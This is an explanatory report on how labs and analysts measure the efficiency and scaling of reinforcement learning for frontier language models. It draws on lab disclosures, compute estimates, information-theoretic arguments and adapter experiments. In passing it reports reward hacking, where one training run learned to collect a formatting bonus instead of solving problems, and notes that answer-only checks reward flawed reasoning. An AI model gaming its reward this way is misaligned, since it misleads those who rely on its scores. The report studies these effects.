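# How labs and analysts assess the efficiency and scaling of reinforcement learning for frontier models

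## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model, and what labs have disclosed about scaling it

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI system makes repeated attempts at a task, a judge or a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Its early successes were in games such as chess and Go, where the result of the game determines the score. Since late 2024, the companies that build the largest language models have applied RL to mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers, and they have reported that adding computing power keeps improving the models.

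Outsiders dispute how efficient reinforcement learning is, how far it can scale, and whether it produces general ability or only skill at the trained tasks. They include the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI. The companies publish little of the information needed to settle these questions, so an assessment has to start with what the training does and what is known outside the labs about its scale.

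### Two stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes a body of typical size, with 30 trillion tokens from web pages, code, books and papers. Pretraining teaches a model a great deal, but not how to work through a long problem or how much reasoning to use on each question.

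RL comes next. Suppose the training software asks the model eight times how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 400. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, it writes eight different solutions. Each complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is called an episode. Suppose three episodes end in 400. In another, the model subtracts the 499 even numbers and the 199 multiples of 5 from 999 without adding back the 99 multiples of 10, which it has subtracted twice, and gets 301. A short program compares each final answer with 400 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because a program can compute it without a human judge.

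In one common method, the software then subtracts the group's average score, here 0.375, from each score, which leaves +0.625 for each of the three successes and −0.375 for each of the five failures. It changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens of the successful solutions slightly more probable and those of the failed ones slightly less. One such update, over a batch of problems, is a training step. According to Epoch AI, Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, went through 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem.

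The program in this example checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 400 through two mistakes that cancel out earns as much as a sound one. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran into this difficulty when training its own coding model. Its post *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company had to keep choosing and building harder ones during the run. For some of these, an AI agent removed a feature from a working codebase, the model had to write the feature again, and the codebase's tests determined the reward.

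Reinforcement learning gives a model one score for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining gives it feedback on every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that the model gains 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training as a result. The improvement appears mostly in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. It gets better at catching its own errors, breaking a problem into steps and dropping an approach that isn't working.

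Good evidence of how much RL adds arrived only in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of successive models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must therefore come from something other than better text prediction. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are an example. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives their losses as between 0.902 and 0.904, while their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index climb from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a distinctly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. From Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7, the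 score rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL, probably correctly. We would also expect the flat loss if, as analysts at SemiAnalysis believe, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. But the comparison can't separate the effect of RL from that of everything else done after pretraining, or better reasoning from longer reasoning.

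### RL compute, inference compute and the logarithmic axis

RL compute is the computation a lab uses once, during the RL stage, including the computation that generates the episodes. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers a query, and it grows with the length of the chain of thought. The two are easy to confuse because RL usually teaches a model to write longer chains of thought, which increases inference compute.

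*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI post that introduced o1, illustrates the distinction. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best. The last two gains came from running o1 more times on each problem, without training it further.

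Charts of either kind of compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal distance to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Suppose a model scores 40% after 1 unit of RL compute, 50% after 10 units, 60% after 100 and 70% after 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, those points lie on a straight line. The relation is log-linear, meaning that multiplying the compute by a given factor always adds the same number of percentage points. On an ordinary axis, the points form a curve that rises steeply and then almost flattens, because the first ten-point gain takes 9 more units of compute and the last takes 900.

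So a lab that reports steady gains and a critic who complains that each gain takes ten times as much compute as the last may be describing the same line. If the vertical axis is a percentage, the line can't continue past 100%. To judge such a chart, readers need to know how many tenfold increases in compute it covers and how much compute it starts from.

### What the labs announced

OpenAI's September 2024 post on o1 had two charts, one plotting AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The charts show that more compute helped on one exam, but the compute axes had no numbers, so the range is unknown. OpenAI also said that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, but did not elaborate.

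OpenAI (2025) made a stronger claim when it announced o3 in April 2025. It wrote that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pretraining of its GPT models, and that it had pushed a further order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in both training compute and inference-time reasoning, with clear gains. Because OpenAI increased both together, readers can't tell how much each contributed. They also can't calculate the absolute amount of compute without knowing how much o1 used.

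There is some doubt about what the ratio compares. During the o3 livestream, OpenAI showed AIME scores for o1 and o3 against a training-compute axis that the presenters did not explain. Epoch AI argued that the axis must show RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute, including pretraining, would have done very badly on the exam. The argument seems sound, but what the axis measures is still an inference. Analysts have since estimated slopes from the o1 and o3 charts, which doesn't require knowing the absolute amounts of compute.

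xAI went further in July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used its 200,000-GPU cluster, Colossus, to run RL "at pretraining scale". (GPUs are the chips that do the training.) It reported a sixfold gain in compute efficiency from new infrastructure and algorithms, a large expansion of its checkable training data beyond mathematics and code, and smooth improvement over a run with more than ten times the compute "used previously".

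The word "previously" in the post is ambiguous. The Information took the comparison to be between the RL stages of Grok 4 and Grok 3, while a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, took it to be between the two models' entire training. The difference matters because if RL had been a small part of Grok 3's training, a tenfold increase in it would still leave Grok 4 a model made mostly by pretraining. The Information's reading fits the post's wording better, since the comparison follows a passage on scaling up RL.

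On a literal reading, the opening slide of the launch video put RL compute level with pretraining compute, but the written post never states this. It is unclear from the slide whether this meant equal FLOP or equal GPU time. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, the usual unit of training compute, while GPU time is how long the chips were busy, regardless of how much computation they did. In pretraining, a chip processes many tokens of a text at once. In RL, the model has to write its attempts token by token, and the chip spends much of that time waiting on memory. xAI charges $3 per million tokens for text that Grok 4 reads and $15 for text it writes, which gives a rough idea of the difference in efficiency. If generation is about five times less efficient, an RL stage with the same GPU time as pretraining would use only about a fifth of the FLOP. xAI probably meant GPU time, since that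 is what a company schedules and pays for, but it has not confirmed this in writing.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) has two plots of the model's progress during RL, one for training problems and one for problems the model did not see in training. For the training problems, Meta reported log-linear growth in both the pass rate for a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. It took the second measure as a sign that the model had become more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Meta wrote that accuracy on the unseen problems grew smoothly and "predictably", but did not call that curve log-linear. It therefore gave the more precise description for improvement on problems the model had practised, which is the weaker result.

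Meta measured compute in steps, but the compute each step uses depends on the number of attempts, their length and the size of the model. Meta also penalised Muse Spark for long thinking, and on some tests, including AIME, its chains of thought grew, shrank sharply, then grew again, so later steps may have used more or less compute than earlier ones. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Meta did not disclose the model's parameter count or architecture, so outsiders cannot convert steps into compute. Microsoft AI also used steps in June 2026, when it reported log-linear gains for MAI-Thinking-1 over thousands of RL steps.

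### How outsiders estimate the missing numbers

When a lab discloses some details of its training, simple arithmetic can give an estimate of the compute used for RL. Phi-4-reasoning is the simplest case. Its RL stage ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, for a total of about 46,000 episodes. Epoch AI read an average length of roughly 10,000 tokens off a graph, which gives about 460 million tokens. By the standard rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the RL stage of this 14-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used for its pretraining.

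Epoch estimated the RL compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra from chip time. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100s, its standard AI chip of the period. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, with the chips doing useful work 30% of the time, this gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model it was built on. Before RL, the developers of both models trained them on worked solutions, many written by other companies' reasoning models. This head start makes them poor guides to RL at the frontier.

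DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, is the more useful comparison. Epoch's Ege Erdil estimated that its RL stage generated around 2 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Pretraining the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so by his estimate RL used roughly 20% as much compute as pretraining. A paper led by researchers at Meta gives a much lower share, 3.75%, for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by RL without first training it on worked solutions.

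One figure is a share of FLOP and the other a share of GPU-hours, but that difference doesn't explain the gap. Generation uses chips inefficiently, so RL should take up a larger share of the hours than of the FLOP, yet the share of hours is the smaller figure. Epoch estimated that V3's pretraining cost about $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which implies 3 million hours. The 3.75% share is then about 110,000 hours. At the conversion rate Epoch used for Nvidia's model, that is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of pretraining. Most of the gap must therefore come from the amount of training. Either R1 received several times as much RL as R1-Zero, or the estimate of 2 trillion tokens was too high. Epoch itself warned of many uncertainties in the figure.

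Estimates for the closed labs are even less precise. In a later piece on AI policy, Epoch AI estimated that o1's RL stage probably used less than 10% of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4o. Its estimate for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours costing $490 million, covers all of training and relies on statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

All these figures also leave out the experiments that come before a final run. Epoch AI found that final runs account for a minority of the computing AI companies use for research and development. The omission may matter a good deal for RL, because labs have to find out by trial which problems and rewards work.

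### The forecast that RL would catch up

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players". He said that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly towards spending hundreds of millions and billions. On this view, the first reasoning models improved rapidly in large part because they came at an unusual time, when labs could multiply their RL budgets by ten for very little money.

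Later in 2025, Epoch AI projected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would match the compute used in the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow no faster than total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

The gap between R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and a frontier of 10²⁶ is 2.2 orders of magnitude. Tenfold growth every four months adds 3 orders of magnitude a year, while the frontier advances by 0.6, so the gap would close in about eleven months. If R1's true figure were five times lower, the gap would close only three or four months later. The growth rate matters much more, and Epoch took it from a single interval, the four months it counted between o1 and o3. But OpenAI had published o1's results in September 2024, seven months before o3. Tenfold growth every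 seven months would close the gap in two years instead of one.

The first evidence since then suggested that RL compute was on the slower path. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's RL stage must have been smaller than the largest training runs. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale the later stages of training productively.

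The clearest cases of RL overtaking pretraining come from Cursor, a much smaller developer. According to the agency Digital Applied, in February 2026 Cursor scaled RL twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute after pretraining than had gone into pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, in May, the company's launch graphic attributed about 85% of total compute to its own further training and RL, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. That share includes additional next-token training, so the part due to RL is smaller. Cursor also started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that another company, Moonshot, had already pretrained. Cursor's figures show that a developer can usefully put more compute into a model after pretraining than went into pretraining it, but not that RL has reached the scale of the largest runs, as Epoch forecast it would.

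In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that a clarification on X confirmed this total includes RL. The RL stage of those models must therefore have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about what Epoch estimated "hundreds of millions" of dollars would buy. Either the RL budgets for these models were below the range Amodei had described, or a dollar buys far fewer operations in RL than in pretraining. The disclosure doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more, and it doesn't give RL's share of the total, which could be half.

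Pretraining has also kept improving as labs have scaled up reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

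## How much a model can learn from each attempt

FLOP and chip-hours measure how much computing RL uses. Ord and Patel count bits to estimate how much a model can learn from it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or 3 bits. A model can learn −log₂ p bits from an event to which it gave probability p. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 6.6 bits at p = 0.01, and nothing at p = 1, because the model was already certain the event would happen.

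### Bits per token and bits per episode

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies this measure to pretraining and RL. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and identifying one takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token of pretraining text. The amount soon falls to about 11 bits, once the model has learned how common each token is. Ord estimates that it is about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. An RL episode with a pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit, however long it is.

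For models of o1's generation, Ord assumes episodes of at least 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text offers about 30,000 bits, while the episode offers 1 bit. Longer tasks widen the gap. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. Ord guesses that 1 million of them were output, which makes the ratio of bits 3 million to 1.

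These results don't quite match the range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 in the essay's summary. The top of the range leaves out the factor of 3, and the bottom corresponds to episodes of about 300 tokens, far shorter than any Ord discusses. The summary also gives the range per hour of training, although the calculation is per token. Because generating text is slow, the gap per hour should be even wider.

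The estimate of 3 bits per token may be too high. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which by his figures has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, giving 3 bits of storage per token. This counts every bit of computer memory that holds a parameter, but networks can't fill all that memory with facts. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small network to memorise random sequences and found that it stored about 4 bits per parameter. If GPT-4 is similar, it could have kept only about 0.4 bits per token. The ratio for a 10,000-token episode would then fall from 30,000 to 4,000, which is still a large gap even if RL learns the maximum possible from each episode.

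Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Partial credit can raise the limit for RL. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever does. Ord guesses that low information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than its depth. A constant information handicap also can't explain why RL's gains rise slowly with compute, because it would shift the performance curve to the right without flattening it.

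### The pass rate

Ord's 1 bit is a best case. In November 2025, Patel wrote bits per FLOP as samples per FLOP times bits per sample. Long episodes reduce samples per FLOP. Patel's essay was about bits per sample, which depends on the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives the correct one a probability of p. In supervised learning, which includes pretraining, the model sees the correct token and learns −log₂ p bits. In RL it learns only whether its own guess was right. The average information in that verdict is the binary entropy,

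H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Pass rate p | Shown the correct answer: −log₂ p | Told only pass or fail: H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits |

A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 learns almost nothing from another failure. Learning is also erratic when successes are rare. With eight attempts per problem and a pass rate of 0.01, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail and the update is zero, while the occasional success produces a large update. At that pass rate, the model would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

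This explains why RL on language models needed good pretraining first. Raising the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5 makes each attempt almost 90 times as informative, and pretraining can do that with far less compute than RL can. It also explains why the order of problems matters so much in RL. The entropy is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. A lab therefore does best to keep supplying problems that the model solves about half the time, as Cursor did. In games, self-play does this automatically, because an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near one half.

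Supervised learning provides at least as much information as RL on average, even when the pass rate is above one half. The first row of the table seems to show RL overtaking it there, as Patel wrongly concluded, because the two columns measure different things. The middle column gives the surprise only when the correct answer is the token the model favoured, while the right-hand column averages over both outcomes. Suppose a model gives 90% to "blue" and 5% each to "grey" and "red". Seeing the answer provides 0.15 bits if it is "blue", but one time in ten it is one of the others and provides 4.3 bits. The average is 0.57 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for guessing "blue" and hearing only "right" or "wrong".

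At every pass rate, learning whether a guess was right gives no more information than learning the correct answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether the guess was right. The two give equal information when there are only two possible answers. This correction slightly strengthens Patel's case, because it removes RL's apparent advantage in the one range of pass rates where it had one.

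Another step in the essay is weaker. Patel redrew the comparison with the pass rate on a logarithmic axis, arguing that each tenfold rise takes about the same amount of compute. The range where RL is useful then takes up only a small part of the axis, at the end. But the scaling laws Patel relied on describe a model's prediction loss, not its pass rate, and it isn't obvious that one translates into the other. If equal amounts of compute instead produced equal proportional cuts in the error rate, raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% would take as much compute as raising it from 0% to 90%, and models would spend much of their training in the range where RL works well. Patel's argument still holds for the many hard tasks that start with a very low pass rate, where RL teaches little until something else raises that rate.

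### Why a few bits can go a long way

In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had at first accepted Ord's reasoning, pointed out that it fits experience badly. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. It often produces strong gains within ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many. The rewards in the whole RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning contained at most about 46,000 bits, one per episode, or less than 6 kilobytes.

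Millidge explains this in terms of signal-to-noise ratio. Pretraining supplies a great many bits, but nearly all of them concern which word comes next. Only a few bear on whether the model can finish a given task, and the rest are noise for that task. RL supplies very few bits, but all of them concern success at the task. Millidge still accepts the part of the original argument that RL can work only when the required change is small, which is why labs first train a model on text that resembles the target task.

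As evidence, Millidge cited a comparison between RL and training a model to reproduce its own successful attempts. Training on successful attempts applies next-token prediction to every token, so it should supply far more bits, but it does worse than RL. If that comparison holds, the amount of information can't be what matters most.

A model's own successful attempts give it no new information beyond the fact that they passed, because the model wrote them itself. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why for policy-gradient methods, the family of RL algorithms that labs use on language models. Each update is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction is the change to the parameters that would make the attempt more probable, and the software computes it from the model and its own text, without reference to the right answer. Any information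 in the update about what is right must therefore come from the score, and a score with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits. With scores of 1 and 0, the update is the same as next-token training on the successes. In general, RL and next-token training on successes differ mainly in how they treat failures.

Training on successes doesn't always do worse than standard RL. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that it was competitive with two standard RL algorithms, including GRPO, the group-average method. They found that most of GRPO's advantage came from discarding problems on which every attempt fails.

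*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows more cleanly that relevance matters, using an artificial task. The researchers trained small models to find the product of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, a task known as parity. A quarter of the training examples showed the running product step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. Networks learn the task easily from step-by-step examples but hardly at all from answers alone. After about 10 million examples of next-token prediction, the models' most probable response was still a guess with no steps, right half the time. When the researchers then switched to RL, accuracy rose to 100% almost at once.

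A little feedback can change a model's behavior a lot. By the end of next-token training, the model imitates the mix of worked solutions and guesses in its training data. It writes out the steps a quarter of the time and is then always right; otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Out of 100 attempts, 25 worked solutions and about 37 guesses pass, so training on the successes raises the share of worked solutions from 25% to 40%. The next two rounds raise it to 57% and then 73%. If the model always gives its most probable response, its accuracy jumps once that share passes one third, which happens in the first round. Next-token prediction had taught the model both habits, but it rewards a model for matching how often each occurs in the data rather than for choosing the one that works.

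Tsilivis and colleagues got this result with several algorithms, including one that trains only on successes. That algorithm became unstable when it sampled very varied attempts and checked only the final answer. Starting RL too early also sometimes failed. They built the task so that the training data already contained correct worked solutions. A few bits are enough when that is true, but how often it is true of the hard problems labs now care about is a separate question.

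### How small a change RL needs

If RL supplies so little information, a model should need very few parameters to store it. Researchers can test this by training an adapter, a small set of new parameters, while keeping the original model frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large matrices. The adapter's size depends on its rank, which can be as low as 1.

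Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full training when it used RL to teach mathematics to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The training covered about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The adapter's 3 million parameters could store nearly twenty times that amount at 2 bits each. The company applied the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards from 5.3 million RL episodes would fit in less than a megabyte.

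Later work supports the finding and suggests that smaller adapters can even do better. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 79% at rank 1, 76% at rank 16 and 73% at rank 64, then fell below 5% at ranks 128 and 256. A higher rank gives an adapter more capacity, so a lack of capacity can't explain the collapse. Unsuitable training settings are a more likely cause, since Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate for each size and saw adapters of different sizes learn almost identically. The *Structure Over Scale* test also used only one random seed.

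*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cut the adapter down to 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, shared across the whole network. RL with this adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with an adapter of the same size, and needed one 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The paper's explanation, which resembles Millidge's, is that a model copying a demonstration has to store all its features because it can't distinguish the ones that matter, whereas in RL only the relevant features correlate with reward over many attempts.

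The run had about 90,000 episodes, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could hold only 208. The ceiling of 1 bit per episode therefore overstates how much the model had to retain. Some of the gain was probably superficial, because in a second set of tests in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K instead of 76%, which leaves little for RL to add. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 40% to 50% with 13 trained parameters and to 55% with full training.

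Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that RL changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for the same result. These experiments, all on mathematics, show that RL can produce a useful change with very little information, but a task that required new knowledge might need much more.

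Tan and colleagues tested that case. They trained the same adapter on a small Qwen model with supervised training and with GRPO. On three-digit addition, which the model already got right 77% of the time, both methods reached about 95%. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO about 57. A second training set contained secrets that the model could not work out from the question, such as a random two-digit code for a made-up user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in these codes, while GRPO stored none. With GRPO, even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed it correctly at most ten times in 1,536 attempts, and it never guessed an eight-digit number correctly.

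The 1-bit limit restricts RL severely when the model rarely produces the right answer, as Patel's formula predicts, and much less when it often does. GRPO did store something about the additions, because each rewarded attempt repeated a complete correct answer. The limit also applies to a particular family of algorithms. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a method could learn much more from each episode if it also trained the model to predict what it observes.

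### RL on a barely pretrained model

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how much pretraining a model needs before RL starts to work. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, they pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied GRPO to each copy. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting. For comparison, they also trained the same copies on worked solutions, with and without RL afterward.

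RL worked surprisingly early in training. After training on only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, and RL raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone, which used no worked solutions, beat training on one worked solution per problem and matched the two methods in sequence.

This is compatible with Patel's argument, even though a pass rate of 2% yields only 0.14 bits per attempt, because the researchers used 32 attempts per problem. If every problem had a 2% pass rate, nearly half of the groups would contain at least one success, and in practice some problems are much easier than others. RL can't work with a pass rate so low that successes almost never appear. Consistent with this, copies that solved more problems before RL generally scored higher after it.

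The early results were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved could depend only on the random seed, and the headline figures come from the seeds that worked. In one failed run, the model learned to earn the formatting bonus and little else. On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL alone did worse than the usual sequence throughout. A model four times the size did not gain more from RL, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining helped a lot. The original mixture was already 20% mathematics, so 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text would probably not have been enough.

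The experiment tested whether RL works early in pretraining, not whether it is efficient. Bansal and colleagues trained every version until it stopped improving, however much compute that took. Their settings list ten passes over about 80,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each problem per pass, or about 26 million attempts in total. If the run completed them all, an average of only 160 tokens per attempt would have exceeded the 4 billion tokens that the earliest version had read in pretraining. Training on worked solutions took a few hours, while RL took several days.

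## How much performance extra RL compute buys

Test scores are more direct evidence of how much the next tenfold increase in RL compute will improve a model. Counting bits can't predict this, because a few useful bits can change a model a great deal. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, Ord measured the slopes of OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3 and concluded that RL yields very little improvement for the compute it uses.

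### Ord's comparison of slopes

The compute axes on the o1 charts are logarithmic but unnumbered, and Ord estimates that each covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. Across that range, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase therefore added 30 points for inference and 16.5 for RL. At the RL rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 60 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,000 times more compute.

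In the chart from the o3 launch, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased by four orders of magnitude. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so the same 60-point climb would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute. Ord rounds this to 10,000. The result also depends on the shape of the curve, so the rounding matters less than it seems to. Ord treats the straight lines as the middle of an S-curve, and a standard logistic S-curve through the same end points gives a factor of about 11,000 for o1 and 4,500 for o3.

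On either reading, RL compute has to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain. A 10-fold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as a 3-fold increase in inference compute, and a 10,000-fold increase about as much as a 100-fold one.

Ord checked this against the number of tokens that different models use. To reach the same score, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3, which fits because o3 had about ten times as much RL compute. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support because it fits only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, and Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. In both comparisons, some of the gain may also have come from better methods or better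 training problems rather than more RL compute.

Ord then converted the result into GPT generations. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Estimates by Epoch AI and the researcher Andy Jones suggest that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three orders of magnitude. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, a jump of one GPT generation takes six of them, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

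Ord calls this estimate an educated guess, and it is very sensitive to its inputs because they enter as exponents. With the unrounded o1 slopes, RL compute must grow by 1.8 times as many orders of magnitude as inference compute, and the estimate drops to about 300,000. If instead 300 times more inference matched the hundredfold increase in training, the estimate would drop to 90,000.

Ord also estimates that labs had scaled RL about a millionfold by October 2025. By the essay's own conversion rate, that scaling improved performance by about one GPT-sized jump, not counting the gains from thinking for longer. Those gains were larger, at least at first. In an example from the first generation of reasoning models, Ord found that making the chain of thought about 30 times longer improved performance much more than RL did at a fixed length.

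### When ten times more RL is cheap

A millionfold increase in RL compute was feasible because RL used almost none at first. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how total training compute grows with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
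| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

On a log-linear curve, every row adds the same number of points. Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, in which OpenAI used about 10% more training compute to get a gain that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the same gain requires 5.5 times as much total training compute. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that the other leading labs were close.

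From there, another millionfold increase is out of reach. For Grok 4's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Ord calculates, it would mean replacing every GPU with five more clusters of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. (Strictly, total compute would grow 500,000-fold, because half of the starting total was pretraining. It makes no practical difference.)

One or two further tenfold increases could still make sense, though. In the table's third row, the extra RL costs 4.5 times as much as the original training run, while tripling the tokens instead adds twice the original inference bill. RL is therefore cheaper if the lab expects that original inference bill to exceed 2.25 times the training cost. For the fourth row, the threshold is about four times the training cost. Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a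 heavily used model might exceed the first threshold and perhaps the second.

### Why RL's curve might be shallow

Ord's essay linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information in each episode. A commenter objected that a constant inefficiency only shifts the curve. If the score is a + b log₁₀ C, where C is compute, making only a ten-thousandth of C useful lowers every score by 4b but leaves the slope, b, unchanged. RL would have to become less efficient as training went on to flatten the curve.

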